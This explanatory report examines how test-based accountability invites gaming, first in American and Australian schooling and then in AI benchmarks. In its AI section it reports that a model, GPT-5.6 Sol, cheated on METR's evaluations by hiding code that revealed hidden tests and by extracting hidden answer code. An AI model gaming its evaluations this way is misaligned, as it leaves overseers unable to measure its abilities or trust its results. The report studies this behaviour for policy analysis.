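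The state test was an imperfect audit measure. Until about 1995, it was the test that newspapers reported and Chicago schools worried about. If teachers stopped preparing pupils for it when the Iowa test became more important, its scores would understate what pupils had learned since.

Jacob also examined individual questions, using years in which pupils took the same version of the Iowa test. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills and by 1.7 points on complex ones such as estimation and data interpretation. Computation with fractions improved by almost 5.7 points, while some kinds of word problem did not improve at all. The Iowa test had more plain computation than the state test, so teachers seem to have shifted towards the skills it tested. The pupils got better at arithmetic, so how much of the gain counts as gaming depends on how much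 one values arithmetic over the skills that improved less.

Reading scores improved about equally on every type of question, but more towards the end of the test. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, correct answers rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. Pupils had apparently become more willing to keep concentrating. Even if they had guessed on every additional question they answered, that would explain only 10 to 15% of the gains on the Iowa test.

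Scores also rose in science and social studies, which did not count, but the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. Chicago schools therefore seem to have favoured the subjects that counted without letting the others decline. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which a company increases its overall effort but puts most of it into the tested hazard.

A newer, broader comparison suggests that state tests still overstate progress, though by much less than Kentucky's did. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared changes on state tests with changes on NAEP in reading and mathematics from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a gap of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. If the gap of 0.05 continued for a decade, it would add up to 0.25, about as much as Chicago's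 entire gain.

The average gap covers only periods when a state kept its test and pass marks unchanged, and only about half of the possible comparisons had usable data. The gap may also include real progress on material that a state teaches but NAEP does not cover. NAEP is imprecise over short periods because each state's sample is small. reardon and colleagues find that even inflated state results can sometimes improve estimates of NAEP progress once an analyst corrects for the bias.

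### Which pupils schools helped and which they stopped counting

A school that needs a certain number of pupils to pass gains most by helping those just below the pass mark. Helping a pupil who is far behind may not change the count, and a pupil who is far ahead passes anyway. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found that after both the Chicago reforms of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle, but not for the least academically advantaged. Requirements differed across grades and years, and the gains suggested that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

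Jacob's results partly agree. Pupils who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range. But gains differed more by school than by pupils' earlier scores. In sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in the weakest schools gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than similar pupils in the strongest ones. Probation mostly threatened weak schools, so the policy directed effort towards disadvantaged schools while giving less help to the pupils furthest behind.

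Regulators can reduce the pass-mark effect without dropping the test. C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends rating schools on an index with as many performance levels as possible and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. A school then gets credit for moving a pupil from very weak to weak. These changes don't address teaching to the test, because schools could still earn credit for gains specific to that test.

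Schools can also raise their average score by excluding low-scoring pupils. The economists David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler studied Florida, where schools could exclude some pupils with disabilities from the results that determined the school's rating. They followed individual pupils and found that, after the state introduced its testing programme, schools became more likely to classify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled.

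Chicago schools also placed more pupils in special education, where many pupils' results did not count. Jacob estimates that by 1998 the testing policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, a relative rise of 14 to 24%. The rise was concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Among sixth-graders with very low earlier scores, these schools increased special-education placements by about 50%, while the highest-achieving schools did not increase them.

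Chicago schools also made more pupils repeat a year before they reached a grade with a compulsory pass mark. In 1997, the share who repeated second grade was twice its earlier level. Some of these pupils may have benefited from another year of teaching, and some of the pupils in special education may have needed the help. Jacob found little good evidence on the long-term effects of either. The changes show that schools responded to the rules about which pupils count, but not how much harm this did.

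### How to find altered answer sheets

Some teachers in Chicago changed pupils' answers or gave pupils the right ones. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt developed a way to detect this from test records by looking for classrooms with two unusual features at once.

The first sign of altered answers is a large jump in scores followed by a poor result the next year, because pupils who have really learned more should keep much of what they gained.

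The second is a suspicious pattern of answers. From each pupil's background and their scores in other years, the method estimates how likely the pupil was to choose each answer. It then searches for several warning signs:

- a run of identical answers on consecutive questions, from pupils who would be unlikely to agree by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole class
- much stronger agreement on some questions than on others, as if someone had changed only part of the test
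- pupils who get hard questions right but miss easy ones

Neither a large jump in scores nor an odd pattern of answers proves cheating on its own. An excellent teacher may produce a large jump, and pupils may share a mistake because they had the same lesson. But in honest classrooms, odd answer patterns should be only weakly correlated with jumps that disappear the next year.

Suppose we have 1,000 classrooms and call the most extreme 5% on each feature suspicious. If the two features are unrelated, about 2 or 3 classrooms will be suspicious on both by chance. If 15 are, chance doesn't explain about 12 of them. Jacob and Levitt used this kind of excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because a careful teacher can change a few scattered answers without leaving a clear pattern.

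Chicago tested the method in 2002 by giving selected classrooms another exam under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged, but pupils in classrooms with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept most of their gains. The method could therefore distinguish good teaching from fraud, which a search for large gains alone cannot do.

Cheating responded strongly even to small changes in incentives, and it increased substantially after Chicago introduced its high-stakes testing policy. It was common enough to justify checks, but Jacob reports that he and Levitt estimated the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the city's score gains.

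### Gains on a test that did not count

No Child Left Behind required states to test pupils every year in grades three to eight. A school that missed its targets for several years had to let pupils transfer and offer them extra tutoring, and it could eventually be closed or have its staff replaced. The law applied in every state, so economists had no unaffected state for comparison. But some states already had similar policies, so the law changed less there. Economists could therefore test whether NAEP scores rose more, relative to their earlier trend, in states where consequences for schools were new.

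By 2007, fourth-graders scored an estimated 0.23 standard deviations higher in mathematics than they would have without No Child Left Behind. Both weak and strong pupils improved. Eighth-graders also improved somewhat in mathematics, mainly those from groups with traditionally low scores. Fourth-grade reading did not improve.

Teaching to the state test cannot easily explain the mathematics result, because the gain appeared on NAEP. Some other change in the same states at the same time could have caused it, but that change would have to raise fourth-grade mathematics scores without raising reading scores. Schools may have more influence over mathematics than reading, since children also learn to read at home. Jacob interprets the larger mathematics gains in Chicago this way. The NAEP gain also doesn't show that state scores were accurate.

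Later earnings are even harder to game, because teachers can't coach pupils for them as they can for a test. They are especially useful in Texas, where RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* questioned how much rising state scores revealed about achievement. In a 2016 study, David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks followed Texas high-school pupils of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated schools mainly by the share of pupils who passed its exam, and it raised the required share over time. The researchers used pupils' earlier scores to predict each school's risk of missing a threshold, then compared year groups at the same school that faced different risks.

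When a school was in danger of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state exam. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. Low-scoring pupils also took more mathematics, which suggests that the schools taught them more instead of just preparing them for the exam.

Schools close to earning a higher rating responded differently. They put more low-scoring pupils into special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the rating. This is probably because leaving out some results can lift a school over the threshold only if few of its pupils are failing. Pupils at these schools gained nothing on average, and the low-scoring ones later had lower attainment and earnings.

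In Texas, pressure to avoid a failing rating helped the pupils it was meant to help, but pressure to earn a high one harmed some of the weakest pupils in better schools, so the policy's effect is hard to sum up in one number. Stricter rules on exclusions might have prevented much of that harm without removing the pressure on failing schools. The study compares different levels of pressure within Texas, so it does not show what would have happened without ratings.

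Even policies that inflate scores can be worthwhile if they are cheap. Jacob estimated that Chicago's programme cost about $447 per pupil a year, including summer school and the extra years for pupils who repeated a grade. A Tennessee experiment cut classes from 22 pupils to 15, which raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations at an estimated $3,501 per pupil a year. Chicago's gain was similar or larger at about an eighth of the cost, but this comparison overstates the programme's value because much of the gain did not carry over to the state test.

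### Why two trials of teacher pay disagreed

Two randomised trials, one in Kenya and one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, tied teachers' pay to pupils' scores and reached opposite conclusions. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer published the Kenyan results in 2010, and Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman published the Indian results in 2011. The schools that could earn the rewards were picked at random, which makes the comparison cleaner than in the American studies.

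| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 200 with bonuses, 100 without |
| Reward | Prizes worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary for teachers in the best and most improved schools | Bonuses that grew with pupils' average improvement |
| Rewarded test | Existing district exams | Tests written for the trial, which outside staff administered |
| Result on the rewarded test | Scores rose | After two years, up 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language |
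| Result without a reward | No gain on a separate exam | Up 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies |

In Kenya, teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or set more homework. More pupils took the exam, because the programme penalised schools for those who did not, but the number who dropped out did not fall. The score gains did not last after the prizes ended. These results are consistent with teachers trying to improve exam results without changing their ordinary teaching much.

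Teachers in India were absent as often as before, but when they were there they gave extra lessons, homework and practice tests. Pupils improved on questions that required understanding as well as on those they could answer by rote. They also improved in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

Researchers in Kenya used another exam to check whether gains depended on the format of the rewarded one, while researchers in India tested other subjects to check whether teachers had neglected them. Better reading and arithmetic can help a child understand a science question, so effort on the rewarded subjects may have directly helped the unrewarded ones. Under the multitask model, a stronger reward does more good when effort on one task helps another.

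The tests may also have differed in how easy they were to prepare for. Kenyan teachers knew the format of an established exam and could drill pupils in it. The Indian tests included unfamiliar questions designed to check understanding, so drilling on past questions would have helped less. Outside staff ran those tests, which left teachers fewer chances to cheat.

The rewards also differed. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, so a teacher could work harder and still receive nothing. Indian schools and teachers earned more money the further they improved beyond a small minimum. Half of the Indian bonus schools paid individual teachers for their own pupils' progress, and the other half shared a bonus among all staff. Both types did about equally well in the first year, so paying a group is unlikely to explain the Kenyan result by itself. In the second year, schools with individual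 bonuses did better.

Muralidharan's later results suggest that the Indian gains reflected more than short-term preparation. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses outscored pupils in schools without bonuses by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.35 in language, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies. The Indian and Kenyan trials differed in several ways at once, so any of those differences could explain the contrast in their results. A new trial could separate two of these differences by offering the same bonus in every school and randomly assigning schools either a familiar exam or new questions each year.

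## When AI developers and models optimise for known tests

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure for three main reasons. The model's training data may contain the test items, which researchers call contamination. The developer may have trained the model on the type of task in the test. The model may also exploit the scoring procedure to collect points without doing the task. Teachers can also leak test items and drill pupils in a format, but a language model can memorise far more than a pupil and may be able to tamper with the scoring during the test.

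### Test items in the training data

Large language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, so a test published online can end up in the training data by accident. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault or missing feature, along with the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. The model has to change the code to pass tests that it cannot see. The problems and the human fixes are public.

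OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included that name and roughly which software release had introduced it.

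OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, changing its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the details itself. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or exact details of the text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

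Questioning a model can prove that it has seen a test item, but a model that fails to recite an item may still benefit from having seen it. Questioning also does not show how many points contamination added. To estimate that, evaluators can write new, equally hard problems and measure how much lower the model scores on them, much as Koretz and colleagues gave pupils a test they had not prepared for.

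The audit also found faults that lower scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required one specific implementation, and others checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer could only have guessed.

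These faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a higher score may reflect contamination rather than skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark after 18 months and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. Its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company then withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Those models found the answers during the test, so removing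 the problems from their training data would not have prevented the copying.

SWE-bench Verified proved unreliable even though three experts had independently reviewed each problem considered for it. A law that names a particular benchmark could therefore require companies to keep using it long after it has stopped working. Benchmark errors can also understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. If a law restricts models that are dangerously good at a task, broken test items could let a dangerous model through by making it look weaker than it is.

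### Training for the type of task

A developer can train a model on tasks like those in a test without using the actual items. This is often legitimate, since a model that practises fixing software may get better at it. The training inflates the score only if the improvement doesn't extend to the other work people take the score to represent.

A search for leaked items will not detect this. Evaluators need to either test the same ability again in a different form or give every model the same practice before comparing them.

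*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such practice for Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. The researchers trained three versions of a small language model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena conversations in its training material. They then tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For ArenaHard, another AI model judged each version's answers against those of a Llama model from Meta.

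| Share of training material from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate without improving its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But MMLU is a weak check here because it does not test how well a model answers open questions. The model may have become more helpful in conversation generally, or only better at the kinds of prompt and answer common on the Arena. Testing it in conversations with users elsewhere would be a better check.

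Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes and does not represent the live ranking. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results correlate at 98.6% with human preference rankings from the Arena. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena material, which is the situation Goodhart warned about. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a gain on ArenaHard, but weaker evidence of how far a model would rise on the Arena itself.

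Task training can also become contamination. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from the Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer that trains on one month's conversations will therefore also train on some of the next month's test items.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can get a higher score without further training by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March.

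This works even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law described earlier.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

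Arena answered that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from the noise by choosing whichever copy happens to score higher. Arena's stronger point is that this advantage shrinks as users cast new votes. In the example above, if the chosen version receives as many new votes as it had before, the 20 extra points shrink to about 10. Arena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as more votes arrive. It also argues that private testing helps developers find versions that really are better.

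The two sides also disagree about fairness. The researchers describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. Some of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit several versions, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that when a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

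If a company took a legal test only once, there would be no later votes to gradually correct a lucky score. If the company could try many versions in private and submit the best result, the regulator would see an inflated score unless it tested the chosen version again. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result, including those of private versions. They also note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

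Selection can also favour style over substance. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Arena voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A developer with many versions could end up choosing the one that best fits those preferences.

### Models that exploit the scoring

In the cases so far, developers or their training data raised the score. A capable model can also raise its own score during the test. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR could not get a reliable measurement.

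METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's evaluation result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

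| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

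A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the six cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only four tasks. METR had the same problem, because discarding cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

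Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard method, but would exceed it if the evaluator excluded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes. The scoring rule would determine whether the law required the safeguards, so lawmakers would have to set that rule along with the threshold.

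How evaluators score cheating also affects developers' incentives. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more appears less capable, and its developer may avoid the safeguards. If cheating counts as success, the developer has a reason to stop the model from cheating, but a weak model that finds an easy loophole looks dangerous. Neither method shows whether the model could have done the task without cheating. Evaluators can learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again.

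Evaluators also have to notice the cheating. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An evaluator who sees only final results may count a successful cheat as a solved task. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even a carefully measured cheating rate may not hold under different prompts.

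METR still reached a conclusion about the risk, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. A rule that relied on the time horizon alone would have excluded this evidence.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

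Some safety benchmarks may reward a developer for making its model more capable, even if the developer does no safety work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites evidence from Ren and colleagues (2024) that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

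Suppose a benchmark measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions. A larger model knows more facts, so it will probably repeat fewer misconceptions even if nobody has tried to make it safer. Users benefit from this improvement, but the same knowledge may help someone plan an attack, which the benchmark does not cover. If a law required a minimum score, a company could pass by building a more capable model, and total risk could still rise.

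Evaluators can subtract the part of a safety benchmark gain that the model's gain in general capability predicts. If, for example, a 10-point rise in capability has usually come with an 8-point rise on the safety benchmark, they would expect the same from a new model that is 10 points more capable. If that model scores 9 points higher on the safety benchmark, only 1 point is left to attribute to safety work.

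This adjustment can be unfair to developers who work hard on safety. The companies with the most money may build the most capable models and also do the most safety work, which would produce the same correlation. Testing one model before and after safety training would better separate the effect of safety work from that of capability. The correlation also doesn't extend to every kind of safety test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that a newer model may be less safe than a much older one because it is capable enough to help design a weapon.

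### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers defined in advance. A typical example is a fixed list of prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful answers. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already expect. Only two look for risks that nobody has foreseen.

If a mandate used only benchmarks of the common type, companies would have little legal reason to look for new dangers. They would also often find it hard to tell what a test had missed, because only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they cover.

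The reviewers also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. This measure leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for insults and 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If users ask for insults a thousand times as often, it will produce a thousand times as many insults as weapon instructions. Counting harmful answers would then make insults look like the larger problem, although one set of useful weapon instructions could do far more damage.

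A regulator therefore needs to know how severe each failure is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those base the levels on research, industry standards or usage policies. If the score is a simple average, a developer could pass by fixing many mild failures while leaving a few severe ones.

These counts cover tests that researchers have built, regardless of how much companies or evaluators use them. A few good benchmarks in wide use would matter more than many poor ones that nobody runs.

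*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) is a wider survey, covering 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. Its evidence on benchmarks in general suggests that many can no longer separate the best models. It cites a 2026 preprint that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning the leading models' scores were close together. It also cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

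Uncertainty matters most near a pass mark. If a model gets 86% on a test of 500 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the pass mark is 85%, the model could easily have failed on a different set of equally hard questions.

### Whether a legal duty would make gaming worse

The developers in these cases were competing for customers and prestige, and no law made their scores a condition of release. Their behaviour shows that pressure to score well can lead to gaming, but it does not show that a mandate would lead to more. Some of the inflation may not depend on developers' incentives. Contamination can happen by accident, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating does not show that OpenAI wanted to mislead METR.

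A law would probably add to the pressure to game tests. A company that fails a compulsory test may have to delay a product, which is a bigger loss than the publicity it forgoes by dropping a few places on a leaderboard. A mandate would also attach consequences to tests whose results matter little to customers now. Few customers choose a model because it knows little about biological weapons, so developers have had little reason to game tests of that knowledge. In Chicago's schools, cheating increased substantially after the city attached serious consequences to its test.

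However, a regulator can have powers that a leaderboard lacks. It can require a company to disclose the results of every version it tested, give evaluators access to a model's reasoning and submit the final version for another test. It can also use questions that the company has never seen and punish false statements. A law might therefore strengthen the motive for gaming while making it harder. In the Indian trial of teacher pay, pupils made real progress when teachers had a strong incentive and outside staff ran tests with unfamiliar questions.

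Lawmakers must grant these powers, and the regulator needs enough staff to use them. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol by agreement. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

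Keeping a test secret can also hide mistakes in it. OpenAI needed several large rounds of expert review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though anyone could inspect its tasks. A regulator that keeps its questions private would have to find and pay its own reviewers.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation to explore private tests. The simulation includes six invented AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, media and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others. The researchers compared each AI model's score on a benchmark with how well that model met the needs of the customers most relevant to the benchmark.

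In the runs with language models, the gap between score and customer satisfaction shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three when all of them became private. It widened on a simulated test of clinical reasoning, for example, because the private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning. The companies had invested heavily in general reasoning, so their scores rose although their models served customers no better.

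The simulation represents privacy mainly as a change in how much each ability counts towards the score. When the researchers kept those weights the same and only withheld the test, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation therefore cannot show how much secrecy would reduce memorisation of real test items. Dave and colleagues say that it "predicts no real market". They suggest using it to study disclosure laws and audits of safety commitments, but they have not run those experiments.

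## Compulsory schooling and violence inside schools

A law that raises the school-leaving age makes young people stay in education without requiring them to score well on anything. Officials and researchers usually judge such a law by how many pupils stay enrolled and how much crime young people commit. Teachers can't drill pupils for either, so these laws provide little evidence about gaming. They provide better evidence about displacement, because they keep some of the teenagers most likely to offend off the streets and in school, where staff often deal with an assault without calling the police. In the earlier accounting of total risk, police-recorded crime is the measured part and violence known only to the school is the unmeasured part.

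### Arrests and school crime in the United States

American states set their own school-leaving ages, usually 16, 17 or 18. D. Mark Anderson's *In School and Out of Trouble?* (2014) uses these differences, with county arrest figures from 1980 to 2008, to estimate how the leaving age affects youth arrests. It compares arrests of 16- to 18-year-olds with arrests of other age groups in the same counties to account for general changes in local crime. A higher leaving age reduced arrests for both property and violent crime. An earlier version of the paper, cited in Pennig's *Compulsory Schooling Laws and In-School Crime* (2012), estimated a fall of about 17% when the age rose from 16 to 18.

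Arrest figures include offences at school only when someone reports them. Pennig calculated from a national survey that public high school administrators did not report 41.3% of the crimes they knew about. Some of the fall in arrests could therefore come from offences moving into schools, where fewer of them reach the police. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If every street offence and every reported school offence led to an arrest, about 41% of this age group's offences would have had to move into schools to cut arrests by 17%.

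Bringing teenagers together may also cause violence that would not have happened elsewhere. In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared ordinary school days with days when pupils stayed at home because their teachers had training. Juvenile property crime was about 14% lower on school days, but violent crime was about 28% higher.

Pupils' own reports also suggest that schools became less safe. *The minimum dropout age and student victimization* (Anderson, Hansen and Walker, 2013) uses the Youth Risk Behavior Surveys of American high-school pupils. Where the leaving age was higher, girls and younger pupils were more likely to say they had missed school because they feared for their safety. Younger pupils were also more likely to report that someone had threatened or injured them with a weapon at school. The evidence that theft increased was weaker. A higher leaving age also changes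 which teenagers are in school to answer the survey, which could change the results even if schools were just as safe. This is less of a problem for younger pupils, who had to attend whatever the leaving age.

*Compulsory schooling laws and school crime* (Gilpin and Pennig, 2015) compared public high schools in states that raised the school leaving age with those in states that did not. Raising it to 18 increased overall crime in schools for four years, especially in metropolitan areas. Raising it to 17 had no detectable effect on overall crime. Schools in states that chose 18 had more physical attacks but fewer violent crimes. In a thesis on the same question, Pennig counts unarmed attacks separately from violent crimes such as rape, robbery and attacks with a weapon. If the article does the same, these schools had more fights but fewer of the most serious offences.

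The results for particular crimes are less certain than the overall increase. The thesis found more drug incidents in schools when the leaving age was 18, but the article found no change at 18 and an increase at 17. Only five states changed their leaving age in the years the thesis covers, and only Indiana, Nebraska and Nevada raised it to 18. So an unrelated change in one of those states could affect the estimate. Gilpin and Pennig combined their results with earlier research on juvenile crime and concluded that crime moving into schools accounted for only a small portion of the fall.

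### Queensland's higher leaving age

*School Indiscipline and Crime* (Beatton, Kidd and Sandi, 2022) followed the same people in and out of school by linking school and police records for 282,702 young people from state schools in Queensland, Australia, which teach about three-quarters of pupils there. Before 2006, pupils could leave when they turned 16 or finished grade 10, whichever came first. From January 2006, they had to stay in education or training until 17, unless they earned a qualification sooner or had a paid job for at least 25 hours a week. The law first applied to people born in 1990.

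The researchers compared people born in 1990–93 with people born in 1987–89. They allowed each group its own steady trend and looked for a jump between the last year group under the old law and the first under the new one. Enrolment in grade 12, the final year of school, jumped by about 9 percentage points, and average time in school rose by 0.3 years. The researchers measured violence at school by counting suspensions for it. Some of these suspensions were for minor acts that would not have counted as crimes.

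| Record | Yearly number per 1,000 people before the law | Change in number | Change in share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent suspensions, ages 16–17 | 17.1 | +15% | +13% |
| Violent offences, ages 16–17 | 10.3 | −2% (uncertain) | +1% (uncertain) |
| Property offences, ages 16–17 | 79.0 | −26% | −12% |
| Drug offences, ages 16–17 | 20.3 | −16% | −23% |
| Violent offences, ages 18–20 | 10.6 | −8% (uncertain) | −10% (uncertain) |
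| Property offences, ages 18–20 | 52.0 | −21% | −8% |
| Drug offences, ages 18–20 | 31.9 | −18% | −15% |

The offences come from police records. Changes marked "uncertain" could easily be due to chance. For every 1,000 people aged 16 or 17, the law led to about 2.5 more violent suspensions a year and about 21 fewer property offences. We can't simply subtract one number from the other, because a shove in a corridor and a burglary do different amounts of harm.

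Displacement into schools cannot explain the fall in offences at ages 18 to 20, when nearly everyone had left school. In *Why Does Education Reduce Crime?*, Bell, Costa and Machin (2018) found a similar pattern after American states raised their leaving ages between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell while the laws kept teenagers in school and stayed lower afterwards, and better education alone did not account for the later fall. Bell and colleagues think that school keeps teenagers occupied during the years when they might have started a criminal career. By the time they leave, they have less criminal experience to profit from and face tougher penalties as adults.

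The Queensland estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise in violent suspensions of about 1% to 28%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the researchers treated each date of birth as a separate group, although the law divided people by year of birth and the data cover only seven years. Some other difference between year groups could also affect the result. As a check, the researchers tested for a jump one year group earlier, as if the law had started then, and found no significant one.

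### Stricter schools, better detection or more violence

Suspensions can rise because principals punish more often. If Queensland schools had become stricter in general, or had struggled to fit in the additional pupils, suspensions for other misconduct should have risen too. Suspensions for drugs, property offences, disruption, and smoking or drinking did not rise detectably, but those for verbal abuse rose by about 15%. Beatton and colleagues report this increase in an appendix but do not discuss it. Pupils may have become more aggressive, or principals less tolerant of aggression.

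The researchers compared pupils within the same school and year to remove the effect of new principals or discipline policies, and the increase in suspensions for violence remained. A separate study of Queensland, *The data and deviance* (2019), argues that the state's schools came to rely too heavily on exclusion. However, it found that exclusions rose particularly for conduct such as refusing to take part in class, rather than for violence or drug use.

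Better detection could also raise the figures without any additional violence. A teacher may suspend a 16-year-old for a punch that would have gone unrecorded in a park. The researchers therefore looked at 15-year-olds, who had to attend school both before and after the reform. Violent suspensions in this group rose by nearly 14%, from 40 to about 45.5 per 1,000 pupils a year. The law did not make 15-year-olds spend more time in school, so extra time around teachers cannot explain this rise. The share of 15-year-olds with at least one violent suspension rose by about 9%, but that increase could be due to chance, so a few repeat offenders may account for much of the rise in suspensions.

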